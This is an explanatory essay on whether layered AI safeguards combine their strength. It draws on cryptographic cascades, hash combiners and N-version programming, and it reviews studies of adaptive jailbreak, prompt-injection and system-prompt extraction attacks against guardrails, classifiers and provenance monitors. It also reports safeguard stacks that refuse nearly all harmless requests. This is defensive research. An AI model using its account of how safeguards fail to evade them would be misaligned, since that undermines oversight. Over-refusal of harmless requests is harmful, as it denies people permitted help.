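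Nasr and colleagues tested each defence in isolation, so their findings apply directly to single layers and only indirectly to stacks of them. They report that their attacks still worked when they combined several guardrails, but give no figures for this. Their appendix does give figures for MetaSecAlign paired with each of the other defences. MetaSecAlign with PIGuard let through 64% of attacks, while PIGuard with the ordinary version of the same model let through 61%, so the pair was no better than PIGuard alone. But MetaSecAlign stopped only 4% of attacks by itself, so the pair would have let through about 59% (0.96 × 0.61) even if the two layers had failed independently. To learn about a stack of stronger layers, researchers have to attack the whole pipeline, as McKenzie and colleagues did. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, as one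 part of a broader defence.

### Vassilev's proof

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that for any finite set of guardrails, there is a prompt that defeats it. His proof has since appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, according to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*.

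Vassilev assumes that an AI system makes all its decisions by computation, that prompts can be of any length, and that the policy forbids infinitely many of them, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding a harmless sentence. The first assumption lets him treat any guardrail as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. He then adapts a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true statement.

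The proof concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement must be true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. Now imagine a program that goes through every forbidden prompt and every possible proof until the checker verifies such a statement, and then outputs that prompt. Its length is about

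log₂ n + c,

where log₂ n is the space needed to write down *n*, and *c* is the fixed length of the rest. If *n* is a million, writing it down takes only 20 bits, so for a large enough *n* the program is much shorter than *n* bits. If it ever found a verified statement, it would output a prompt that supposedly no program so short could output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify any of these statements, although infinitely many are true.

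Vassilev's proof does not support the conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The statement that the checker cannot verify is about the length of programs, which a guardrail does not need to know to recognise a request for a bomb recipe. The prompts in the proof also come from the set that Vassilev defines as blocked by the policy. A guardrail that refuses every request is finite, yet no prompt can get past it. A correct version would have to require that the guardrail also lets useful requests through.

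Vassilev's informal argument is more convincing. A request to explain how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief, and a finite set of rules cannot settle every such ambiguity without refusing some honest users. He also offers a version of the theorem for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. That limit makes the number of prompts finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones could exist in principle. He points out that there are not enough resources on Earth to test them all, but this shows only that making the list is impractical, not that it is impossible.

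Even if a defeating prompt must exist, it could be too hard to find in practice. Every cipher with a 128-bit key has a key that unlocks it, but an attacker making a billion guesses a second would need about 5 × 10²¹ years on average to find it. Vassilev acknowledges that his proof doesn't show attackers how to find a defeating prompt. He recommends constant red-teaming and updates, along with plans to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Help Net Security quotes his goal as a state where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources", which is also what supporters of layers want. The low attempt counts that Nasr and colleagues recorded are stronger evidence against current safeguards than the theorem is, because they indicate how hard a working attack is to find.

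### How much computing power to assume

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power. Defenders can reply that this is the wrong standard for a deployed system, because most people who attack a commercial chatbot have a limited budget and may lose their accounts after a few suspicious requests.

Nasr and colleagues answer that they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They accept that security can rest on the computing power an attack needs, as in cryptography, where an attack would need more than anyone has. But they do not count a defence as secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can beat it in 24 hours. Athalye and colleagues took a similar view in 2018, writing that a defence is no more robust if finding an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

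Designers also misjudge how much computation an attack will take. One defense in the 2018 re-test protected a model by randomly resizing and padding each image. Its designers' strongest attack left the model 32.8% accurate, and they dismissed a more thorough one as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out an attack of that kind, which reduced accuracy to zero.

This is a good reason to distrust a designer's estimate of how much effort an attack takes, but a developer deciding whether to release a model still needs some estimate. Nasr and colleagues' figures may be too low for that decision, because when their search program attacked a detector, it received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a real attacker may not see, and no one was monitoring its account. They agree that future work should examine how efficiently attackers can get past such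 defenses.

They also left out a group of defences that their attacks could not have beaten in most of the chosen scenarios. An agent with one of these defences decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted text, so instructions hidden in that text cannot add new actions. But such an agent can do fewer kinds of task, because many tasks require it to read something before deciding what to do next.

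## The case for safeguards whose strength does not depend on the attacker's ingenuity

Some people think every stack of safeguards should contain at least one layer whose designers can state exactly what it prevents and under what conditions. Examples include encryption, isolating a program from anything it could damage, setting fixed rules on what a program may do, and making an agent choose its actions before it reads any untrusted text. To rely on such a layer, designers only have to check that its conditions hold, and they can do this even for attackers nobody has encountered. By contrast, nobody can calculate in advance how many of a stronger attacker's attempts a classifier will miss.

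The idea is old in computer security. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, draws on a 1972 report about the reference monitor, the part of a system that decides which actions to allow. The monitor should be tamper-proof, check every action, and be small enough for engineers to verify completely. Shkolnikov points out that a written instruction telling a language model to police itself meets none of these requirements, since later text can override it.

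Cryptographers have worked out more precisely than anyone else what a stack gains from a strong layer.

### Encrypting a message twice

A cascade of ciphers encrypts a message with one cipher and then encrypts the result with another, using independently chosen keys. Every message goes through every stage, unlike in a cascade of classifiers. The intuitive claim that a cascade is at least as strong as its strongest cipher needs proof, because the second cipher could conceivably undo some of the first one's encryption.

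Even and Goldreich (1984), in *On the Power of Cascade Ciphers*, argued that encrypting a message with two ciphers in sequence is no less secure than using either one alone. An attacker with a program that breaks this cascade could use it to break the second cipher. The attacker picks a key for the first cipher and runs the program on the second cipher's output as if it came from a cascade using that key. The program returns the message that would have entered the cascade, and encrypting that message with the first cipher and the chosen key gives the text that entered the second. This takes hardly any more work than breaking the cascade, and a similar argument applies to the first cipher. If either cipher is unbreakable, no program can break the cascade.

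*Cascade Ciphers* (Maurer and Massey, 1993) shows that this argument holds only if the attacker ignores which messages are likely, and most successful codebreakers have relied on that knowledge. The paper's counterexample has a four-letter alphabet and two ciphers, each with two equally likely keys.

| Letter in | First cipher, key 0 | First cipher, key 1 | Second cipher, key 0 | Second cipher, key 1 |
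|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | C | C | D |
| B | D | D | D | C |
| C | A | B | A | A |
| D | B | A | B | B |

Suppose the sender only ever writes A or B, and the attacker knows this. The first cipher is useless, because it always turns A into C and B into D. The second cipher is perfect on its own, because it is equally likely to turn either letter into C or D. In the cascade, however, the second cipher receives only C or D from the first, and it always turns C back into A and D back into B, so the message comes out unencrypted whatever the keys.

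Maurer and Massey then proved that a cascade is at least as hard to break as its *first* cipher. This result is weaker, but it holds even if the attacker knows which messages are likely. Giving the attacker every key except the first cannot make the attack harder. With those keys, the attacker can strip off the later ciphers but must still break the first, and the other keys give no clue to its key because the sender chose them independently. In the example, putting the strong cipher first would have kept the message secret.

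If the order of the ciphers makes no difference, any of them can count as the first, so the cascade is at least as strong as its strongest cipher. Order makes no difference for additive stream ciphers, which use the key to generate a long string of bits and add it to the message bit by bit. The designers don't need to know which cipher is strongest, but the keys must be independent, because adding the same string twice cancels it out and returns the original message.

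Both results guarantee only the strength of a single layer, far less than the product rule would suggest. Cryptographers can prove more if they assume an ideal cipher, in which each key scrambles the text in its own random way. Gaži and Maurer, in *Cascade Encryption Revisited*, applied this assumption to ciphers the size of DES, an old standard with 56-bit keys. A second layer adds little, because an attacker can work from both ends and meet in the middle. Three layers are secure against anyone who makes fewer than about 2⁷⁸ queries, and five layers against about 2⁸³. Five keys have 2²⁸⁰ possible combinations, so the proven strength is a tiny fraction of what multiplication would give. For longer cascades, it levels off near 2⁸⁸. These figures are minimums, so the true strength may be higher. Some special constructions gain more from stacking, such as one in *Computational Indistinguishability*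 that adds random offsets before and after the cascade.

None of these theorems shows that any particular cipher is strong. Maurer and Massey note that no known design method produces a provably secure cipher. Even and Goldreich showed that proving long cascades hard to crack would also prove P ≠ NP, a famous unsolved problem in computer science. Maurer and Massey therefore recommend combining a few stream ciphers that rely on different principles, so that the message is exposed only if all the principles fail.

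### Joining two hash functions

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of bits that serves as its fingerprint. Two texts with the same hash form a collision, which a forger can use to pass off one document as another. If a hash has *n* bits, about 2^(n/2) random texts will probably include a collision, so defeating a 128-bit hash takes about 2⁶⁴ attempts. For more security, engineers sometimes joined two 128-bit hashes end to end to make 256 bits, which should raise the number of attempts to 2¹²⁸. According to the folklore that Joux describes in *Recent advances on iterated hash functions*, this was risky with two similar hash functions but should be fine with independent ones.

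Joux (2004), in *Multicollisions in Iterated Hash Functions*, proved the folklore wrong. Most practical hash functions are iterated, which means that they process a text one block at a time and update an internal state after each block. The attack exploits this in four steps:

1. Find two different blocks that take the first hash function from its starting state to the same next state. This costs about 2⁶⁴ attempts.
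2. Find another such pair that starts from the new state. Either of the first two blocks can go before either of the second two, which makes four texts with the same hash.
3. Continue until there are 64 pairs. They combine into 2⁶⁴ texts, all with the same first hash, at a cost of 64 × 2⁶⁴ = 2⁷⁰ attempts.
4. Look among these texts for two that also have the same second hash. There are enough of them to expect a collision.

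The total work is about 2⁷⁰, so the second hash makes the attack only about 64 times harder, rather than the 2⁶⁴ times implied by the product rule. Joux's attack works even if the second hash is an ideal random function unrelated to the first, so independent designs are not enough to justify multiplying the layers' strengths.

The attack requires a small internal state. Joux could not find a published research scheme that it broke, partly because some designers had taken precautions. The designers of the RIPEMD hash family had proposed swapping part of the state between the hash's two halves as they ran, which blocks the attack. Lucks (2004), in *Design Principles for Iterated Hash Functions*, showed that a larger internal state also improves security against such attacks.

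Joined hashes were nevertheless in wide use. *MD5 Is Weaker Than Weak* (2009) gives the example of SSL 3.0 and early versions of TLS, the protocols that secure web connections, which joined the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 to "hedge bets". Wong's *complexities of attacks on MD5 and SHA-1* lists later estimates from *Transcript Collision Attacks* (2017). The estimated work to find an ordinary collision was 2¹⁶ for MD5, 2⁶¹ for SHA-1 and 2⁶⁷ for the pair. For a more flexible attack, in which the forger chooses how each text begins, it was 2⁷⁷ for both SHA-1 alone and the pair. *Transcript Collision Attacks* recommends removing both functions from internet protocols immediately.

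Joining hashes does guarantee that a collision is no easier to find than one in the stronger hash, because any collision in the joined hash has to be a collision in both parts. Bao, Dinur and colleagues (2019), in *Generic Attacks on Hash Combiners*, describe this as the minimum that people hope for from combining hashes. Whether a design achieves even that minimum depends on how it combines them. Gaëtan Leurent and Lei Wang titled a paper on the subject "The Sum Can Be Weaker Than Each Part", according to the blog post *Eurocrypt 2015* (2015).

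Cryptographers can usually guarantee that a well-built stack is about as strong as its strongest layer, but only in special cases that it is much stronger. This guarantee offers little protection if every layer is weak, which is a good reason to make sure at least one layer is strong.

### A filter for known secrets

Two studies from 2026 compare a fixed rule with safeguards that rely on a language model's judgement. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid three secrets, including a database access code, in a chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. An attacking program with black-box access tried to extract them through ordinary chat. In each of up to 500 rounds, it sent ten messages and rewrote the most successful ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro served as both attacker and defender, with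 its built-in safety filters switched off.

The team scored each answer 0.30 for every secret it contained, 0.10 for the chatbot's name and 0.05 for each copied passage of seven or more words. Four of the defences changed the wording or layout of the prompt. Another screened incoming messages with fixed patterns and a classifier. The output filter was ordinary code that blocked any answer containing text from the system prompt. The table shows when each defence first let through an answer that scored 0.9 or more.

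| Defence | Round of first serious leak |
|---|---|
| Screening of incoming messages | 39 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Marking the user's message as data | 84 |
| Ranking the system prompt above the user | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | None in 500 |
| All of the above combined | None in 500 |

A short test would have made the defense look much stronger. With security rules at both ends of the prompt, only 0.4% of attacks leaked anything in 25 rounds, and the worst leak scored 0.05. Over 277 rounds, the rate rose to 3.8% and the worst score to 0.95. In each campaign that ended in a serious leak, scores stayed low for a long time and then jumped in a single round, so a tester who stopped just before the jump would have had little warning.

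Deep and colleagues then ran the output filter and the full combination three times each, and nothing leaked. They count 15,000 attacks in total, although six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000. When they removed the output filter from the combination, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, with a worst score of 0.10. They conclude that layers which rely on the model can limit the damage but cannot be trusted to prevent leaks. Their result supports layering somewhat more than this conclusion suggests. A score of 0.10 is too low to include a secret, so even without the filter the combination kept all three secrets for 500 rounds, while none of the remaining layers had lasted 300 alone. However, this was a single run, and there were many sudden jumps elsewhere, so nobody can be confident that the combination would have kept the secrets for longer.

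The output filter's perfect record is less impressive than it looks because the scoring program searched for copied text, which the filter also blocked. Hardly any answer could pass the filter and still count as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs would miss a secret that the model had reworded, encoded or spelled out letter by letter. Against other defences, their attacker sometimes learned about a secret from the pattern of refusals, without the model printing it. The filter guarantees only that answers don't contain certain strings, so secrets could still leak in other ways. Their advice to keep passwords out of prompts offers more protection, since a model cannot reveal a password it never received. Most of the team also work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

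### A limit on who can give orders

Shkolnikov, an independent researcher, applied a fixed rule to actions. His system ranks each input by the channel it arrives through. The operator's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's request, then documents, then web pages. A monitor outside the model keeps track of the ranks. Anything made from several inputs gets the lowest of their ranks:

rank of result = min(ranks of inputs).

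Mixing a web page with the operator's instructions cannot give the result the operator's authority. The monitor takes the task from the highest-ranked instruction and allows an action only if the inputs that control the action rank high enough. Nothing an attacker writes on a web page changes the page's rank. The guarantee does not depend on the model either, so even a supplier who had secretly trained the model to cheat could not use it to authorise an action.

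There are only a few ranks, so Shkolnikov could check every case up to a certain number of inputs. No low-ranked input changed the task or authorised an action in any of the 8,729 cases. The result extends to any number of inputs because adding more can never raise the lowest rank.

The monitor does not control what the model writes. To do that, Shkolnikov had the same model, a version of Google's Gemma 4, rewrite lower-ranked text as plain facts with any commands removed. He used an automated search to improve the model's instructions for this step, without training the model. The system resisted 27% of new attacks without the rewriting and 94% with it, though its ordinary answers became slightly worse. Against adaptive attackers, one of whom had a reconstructed copy of the rewriting step, it resisted 87%. In one failure, the system wrote a haiku instead of summarising the relationship between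 two characters.

The attackers made only 12 attempts at an unauthorised action, and none succeeded, so the proof is much better evidence than the test. The 87% is also uncertain. It comes from 30 scenarios with up to ten tries each, whereas Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800, and Shkolnikov was testing his own system. The proof assumes that the monitor works, that the program carrying out the actions follows its decisions, and that every input is labelled correctly. If the software labelled a web page as the user's request, the page would have the user's authority. An authorised action can also do harm if its content is wrong. The system kept out 82% of planted false facts, so some could still end up in a report the user asked it to send.

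### What a guarantee leaves out

Critics of this approach point out that a guarantee covers only the property its designers stated. The haiku broke no rule about authority, and a reworded password would not break a rule about copied text. Designers can also leave out a condition, as Even and Goldreich did when they did not state that their argument ignored what attackers know about likely messages. Maurer and Massey later used a toy alphabet to show how much this mattered.

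Proofs and programs can also contain mistakes. Gaži and Maurer found and repaired several errors in an earlier proof about triple encryption. Swept AI has seen products that stored their prompts in the user's browser, where an attacker could edit them. Deep and colleagues warn that an output filter would be just as easy to bypass if the answers were stored there. Anthropic's first classifier prototype had a similar fault, releasing extra text after it raised an alarm. Supporters of guarantees can reply that engineers are more likely to find such faults in a small, exactly specified program than to find every weakness in a classifier. This is why the 1972 requirements include a monitor small enough to verify.

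A more awkward objection is that even a cipher's strength depends partly on the attacker's ingenuity. Maurer and Massey distinguish a problem's intrinsic difficulty, which never changes but is usually unknown, from its historical difficulty, which falls as people discover better methods. MD5 produces a 128-bit hash, so finding a collision should take about 2⁶⁴ attempts, but cryptanalysts reduced this to 2¹⁶. A longer key protects against faster computers but may not help against a better method of attack. Shkolnikov's rule about ranks is safer here because its proof does not assume that any problem is hard. Confidence in a cipher rests on a public record of capable people failing to break it, and most AI safeguards lack such a record.

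The hardest limit is that nobody has an exact rule for whether a text is harmful. Deep and colleagues' filter can be exact because the developer has a complete list of the secrets. No such list exists for Vassilev's question about how people break banks' encryption, or for dangerous chemistry, where the same fact may appear in a textbook and in instructions for a weapon. Shkolnikov's monitor avoids the problem by checking only where a text came from, not its content. That works when the danger is an action, such as sending money, but not when the danger is the answer itself, as with the model behind four layers described at the start.

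A developer who wants a guarantee has to base it on a rule about something easy to define, such as who can use the model. If access requires a cryptographic credential, an attacker cannot get in by wording a request cleverly. But this rule also shuts out every honest user without a credential, and it does not limit what someone with one can ask. To let the public use the model for ordinary chemistry while withholding help with weapons, the developer still needs classifiers and trained refusal, whose error rates the developer can only estimate by testing.

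## Do the layers fail together or independently?

Multiplying the layers' error rates gives the rate at which they all fail together only if their errors are independent. If the errors are correlated, a developer who has tested each layer separately also needs to know how strong the correlation is to calculate that rate.

### The joint miss rate

Let X₁ equal 1 when the first layer misses an attack and 0 when it catches it, and define X₂ in the same way for the second layer. The average of X₁ is the first layer's miss rate, p₁, and its standard deviation is √(p₁(1 − p₁)). The product X₁X₂ equals 1 only when both layers miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. A correlation, ρ, is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, divided by the two standard deviations:

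ρ = (joint miss rate − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Rearranging this gives

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two layers each miss 5% of attacks, their joint miss rate is 0.05² + (0.05 × 0.95)ρ, or 0.0025 + 0.0475ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. The first term is the product rule, which assumes the layers fail independently, and the second corrects it for correlation.

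| Correlation (ρ) | Attacks that both layers miss | Share of the first layer's misses that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 34% |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 62% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

If two layers each miss 5% of attacks, a correlation of 0.3 between their misses makes joint misses almost seven times as common as the product rule predicts. The second layer is still worth having, since it stops two-thirds of the attacks that get past the first, but the developer may have expected it to stop 95%. Layers can also do better than independence if their misses are negatively correlated. At a correlation of about −0.05, the joint miss rate falls to zero because each layer catches everything the other misses.

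### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models had classifiers around them. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and takes the majority answer. Its supporters expected separate teams to make unrelated mistakes.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum, explained why the versions might fail together even if the teams never spoke to each other. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of all programmers whose version would fail on it. This is a measure of how difficult the input is. If we pick two programmers at random, each one's version fails on *x* with probability θ(*x*), and both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

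joint failure rate = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The squared average is the product rule's estimate, so the rule underestimates joint failures by the variance. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely for most programs. They also warned against treating a low failure rate as a sign of independence, because a few inputs may still be much harder than the rest.

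They illustrated this with two coins. Under one condition each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another each has a 60% chance. If someone picks the condition at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

The effect is much larger when most inputs are easy and a few are hard. Suppose that 90% of attacks are easy to recognise, and each of two safeguards misses 1% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each safeguard misses 41% of those. Each safeguard then misses 5% of attacks overall (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41). If their errors within each class are independent, the share that both miss is

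0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² ≈ 0.017,

or 1.7%. This is the figure in the table for a correlation of 0.3, although these safeguards need not share any code, training data or design flaw. A third safeguard of the same kind would reduce the joint miss rate to 0.7%, while the product rule promises 0.0125%. An attacker who learns to send only hard attacks would get past two safeguards 17% of the time.

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in real programs, so they tried distributions they thought plausible. In one, the average version failed on two inputs in 10,000, and no input caused more than 10% of versions to fail. A system that took a majority vote would need 17 versions to bring failures below one in a billion, but a designer who assumed independence would have expected five to be enough. These numbers don't apply directly to safeguards in series, where an attack has to beat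 every layer, not just most of them.

Their result is also an average over all pairs of programs that might be written. Two particular programs may fail on completely different inputs, so a designer who can find such a pair may do better than the average.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of the independence assumption. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

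The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. At these rates, if the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, including two on which eight versions failed.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, and rounding made their answers wrong in borderline cases. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line with the middle point as the vertex of the angle. The shared faults occurred across both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems also made mistakes that others made.

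Having several versions still helped. The average single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while a majority vote among three failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about one.

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They called its programming process casual, its problem small and its 200 acceptance tests too few. A UCLA study with stricter procedures had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA team had counted identical faults without testing whether its programs failed on the same inputs. Such a count can miss shared failures, because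 in their own experiment faults in seemingly unrelated parts of two programs had often caused failures on the same input. They added that the UCLA specification prescribed much of the design, which left the programmers less room to differ.

Knight and Leveson also pointed to a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which reached the same conclusion as theirs. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991), in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, compared multi-version systems with single programs, and their team included both Knight and one of his critics, John Kelly. This is fairly strong support, although student programs may differ from industrial ones, and Knight and Leveson limited their own conclusion to the program they had studied. In a later paper, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version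 Programming*, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still described the correlation of faults as "a debatable topic". There is more agreement that diversity helps to some extent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, read the known experiments as confirming that diverse versions are on average more reliable than a single version.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot justify assuming independent failures in a system that must almost never fail. This weakens the IAEA's point that moderate failure rates are easy to measure, because engineers also need to know how often the levels fail together, and joint failures may be too rare to measure.

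### From bugs to attackers

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue that probability applies to deliberate attacks because it describes the system owner's uncertainty about who will attack, when, and by what method. They are replying to some security specialists who object that probability has no place in their field because attacks are not random. Engineers once raised the same objection about software bugs. A program with a bug fails every time the same conditions recur, but nobody knows when those conditions will next occur, so probability can describe its failures too.

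Littlewood and Strigini concede that the numbers will often be poor. There may be good data on vandalism by large crowds, but hardly any on a single attack by a hostile government. They argue that the models are still useful for comparing designs and finding which assumptions matter most. Someone who declares a system "sufficiently secure" has made a judgement about probability anyway, and using a model at least opens the reasoning to criticism.

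They describe three ways to make layers fail differently:

- **Separation** keeps the teams or components apart so that mistakes don't spread from one to another. The most it can aim for is independence, and Eckhardt and Lee's model explains why it usually achieves less.
- **Forced diversity** requires different methods for the same job, in the hope that different inputs will be difficult for each method. In theory this can produce a negative correlation.
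- **Tailored diversity** uses knowledge of each layer's weaknesses. Designers make every layer especially strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others.

A variation on the earlier example shows how much tailoring could achieve. Suppose that 80% of attacks are easy for both safeguards, 10% are hard only for the first and 10% are hard only for the second. Each safeguard still misses 1% of the attacks that are easy for it and 41% of the hard ones, so each misses 5% overall. But both now miss only

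0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.41 × 0.01 = 0.0009,

or 0.09%, which is better than independence. An attacker who sends only attacks that are hard for one of the safeguards succeeds 0.4% of the time, compared with 17% when both safeguards had trouble with the same attacks. To build such a pair, however, the designers must know in advance which attacks each layer is likely to miss. A stronger attacker may find a new kind that is hard for both.

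Repairing the layers can also make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging several versions of an ordinary program makes each version more reliable but may make them less diverse. Similarly, if a developer retrains every classifier on the same red team's attacks, each classifier could miss fewer attacks, but the ones they still miss might increasingly be the same.

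### Seven safeguards around two older models

Despite this earlier work, recommendations to stack safeguards around language models seldom included measurements of how often the safeguards fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) set out to measure this in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small 2023 model with publicly downloadable weights, and later repeated the work with Llama 2, another small open model from that year.

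Alotaibi and Ahmed ran an automated attack program three times against each safeguard to try to get answers to 100 harmful requests. The program had information about which defence was in place and tried a median of 720 prompts for each request. They also sent 100 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones. The table gives the results for Vicuna with each safeguard alone.

| Safeguard | How it works | Attack success rate | False refusals |
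|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the main model finds improbable | 72% | 8% |
| Anomaly filter | Looks for unusual surface patterns, without using a model | 74% | 8% |
| Early probe | Reads activations near the start of the main model | 75% | 15% |
| Middle probe | Reads activations halfway through the main model | 73% | 26% |
| Refusal prompt | Adds a standing instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 39% |
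| Perturbation vote | Runs several garbled copies of the request and follows the majority | 65% | 20% |
| Guard model | Uses a separate model to classify requests and answers | 3% | 26% |

Only the guard model stopped most attacks. The perturbation vote helped a little, and the other five made no clear difference.

Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that people have confused three measurements:

- **Requests that defeat both layers.** The tester attacks each layer separately, with prompts designed for that layer, and checks whether the same harmful requests succeed.
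- **Prompts that defeat both layers.** The tester gives both layers identical prompts and counts the ones that get past both. The correlation in the formula for the joint miss rate refers to this.
- **Attacks that defeat the whole stack.** The tester attacks the assembled system, as a real attacker would.

None of these results determines the others. An attacker may have one prompt that gets bomb instructions past a filter and another that gets them past a guard model, but no single prompt that gets them past both. Each layer would then fail when tested alone, but the two together could still stop the request.

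The attack program also works partly at random, so it may succeed on a request in one run and fail on it in the next. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore ran it three times against Vicuna with no safeguards and compared the requests on which it succeeded. The average correlation between runs was 0.62, which reflects only the attack, the grading and differences in how easy the requests are. They used this figure as a control, so the correlation between two safeguards must exceed it before anyone can conclude that the safeguards share a weakness.

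Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, the correlations across requests ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The highest was only 0.026 above the control, while the control's three estimates differed by up to 0.094, so no pair was distinguishable from an attack that succeeds on the same requests twice. Without the control, these correlations would look like strong evidence of shared blind spots.

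Most of the correlation arose because some requests were more likely to succeed than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed accounted for how often each request succeeded without any safeguard, the average correlation fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. A second statistical method attributed 83% of the correlation to request difficulty. This is the effect that Eckhardt and Lee had predicted for software. It does not mean that the safeguards were independent, and correlation is equally harmful whatever its cause. But the cause does affect the remedy, since training the main model to refuse the requests it answers too readily would probably help more than replacing one weak filter with another of a different design.

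The test with identical prompts produced an even more misleading number, a correlation of 1 between the likelihood filter and the early probe. Neither layer had blocked any of the 800 prompts, so both passed on Vicuna's own answers. A correlation of 1 would normally mean that the layers share every weakness. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always running the same prompts against the model without safeguards, which makes it easy to spot layers that block nothing.

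They also repeated the experiment with a second attack program, a language model that rewrites its own prompts. It tried a median of only 24 prompts per request and did worse against every safeguard except the guard model, where its success rate was 19% compared with the first program's 3%. A test with the first program alone would have made the guard model look much stronger than it was. The correlation results were the same for both programs, with no pair distinguishable from the control.

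### What six layers achieved together

All seven layers together let through 2.3% of attacks, compared with 3.0% for the guard model alone. This difference is too small to show whether the other six layers contributed anything, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested those six without the guard model.

In separate runs, the attack beat all six safeguards on 47% of requests. That was the predicted rate for the assembled stack, which actually let through 57%. The best single layer, the perturbation vote, let through 65%. The stack may therefore have been somewhat better than its best layer, although the margins of error overlap (51–62% for the stack and 59–70% for the vote). None of the four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled did better than its stronger layer alone.

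Multiplying the six separate success rates would have given about 14%. This is too low, partly because each rate already includes the requests that Vicuna itself refuses, so multiplying them counts the same refusals six times.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between 47% and 57% to interactions between the layers. Their own control suggests that luck explains much of it. Two runs against the unprotected model, each succeeding on 74% of requests with a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on only

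0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67,

or 67%. Their method of prediction would therefore credit a second layer that doesn't exist with stopping seven attacks in every hundred. It also predicted 67% for the two probes together, and the measured figure was 75%, about the same as for no safeguards at all. Whatever the cause, predictions made from separate tests were too optimistic in every comparison large enough to show a difference. An attacker who fails through bad luck can usually try again.

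The results with Llama 2 were similar but less informative because the attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests even without safeguards. The six layers together let through 6.3%, more than the predicted 1.3% and the 5.3% that the refusal prompt let through alone. The seven-layer stack stopped all 300 attacks, but it was useless in practice because it also refused all 500 harmless requests in the two test sets.

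### False refusals as the price of depth

False refusals tend to accumulate as designers add layers in series, but correlation reduces them, whereas it makes joint misses more common. For two layers with false refusal rates f₁ and f₂,

requests refused = f₁ + f₂ − requests that both refuse.

If two layers each refuse 5% of harmless requests, together they refuse 9.75% when their errors are independent but only 6.9% when their errors have a correlation of 0.6. A layer that catches different attacks from the others may also refuse different honest users.

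Vicuna's seven safeguards, tested separately, refused a combined 60 of the 100 harmless requests. If their errors had been independent, they would have refused about 81, so their false refusals overlapped. But the full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. Luck cannot explain these extra refusals, because the test involved no search for prompts and gave the same result in all three runs. The refusal prompt changes Vicuna's instructions and the perturbation vote garbles the request, and this interaction produced refusals that neither layer caused alone. On another 400 harmless requests, chosen to test for excessive caution, the stack refused 398.

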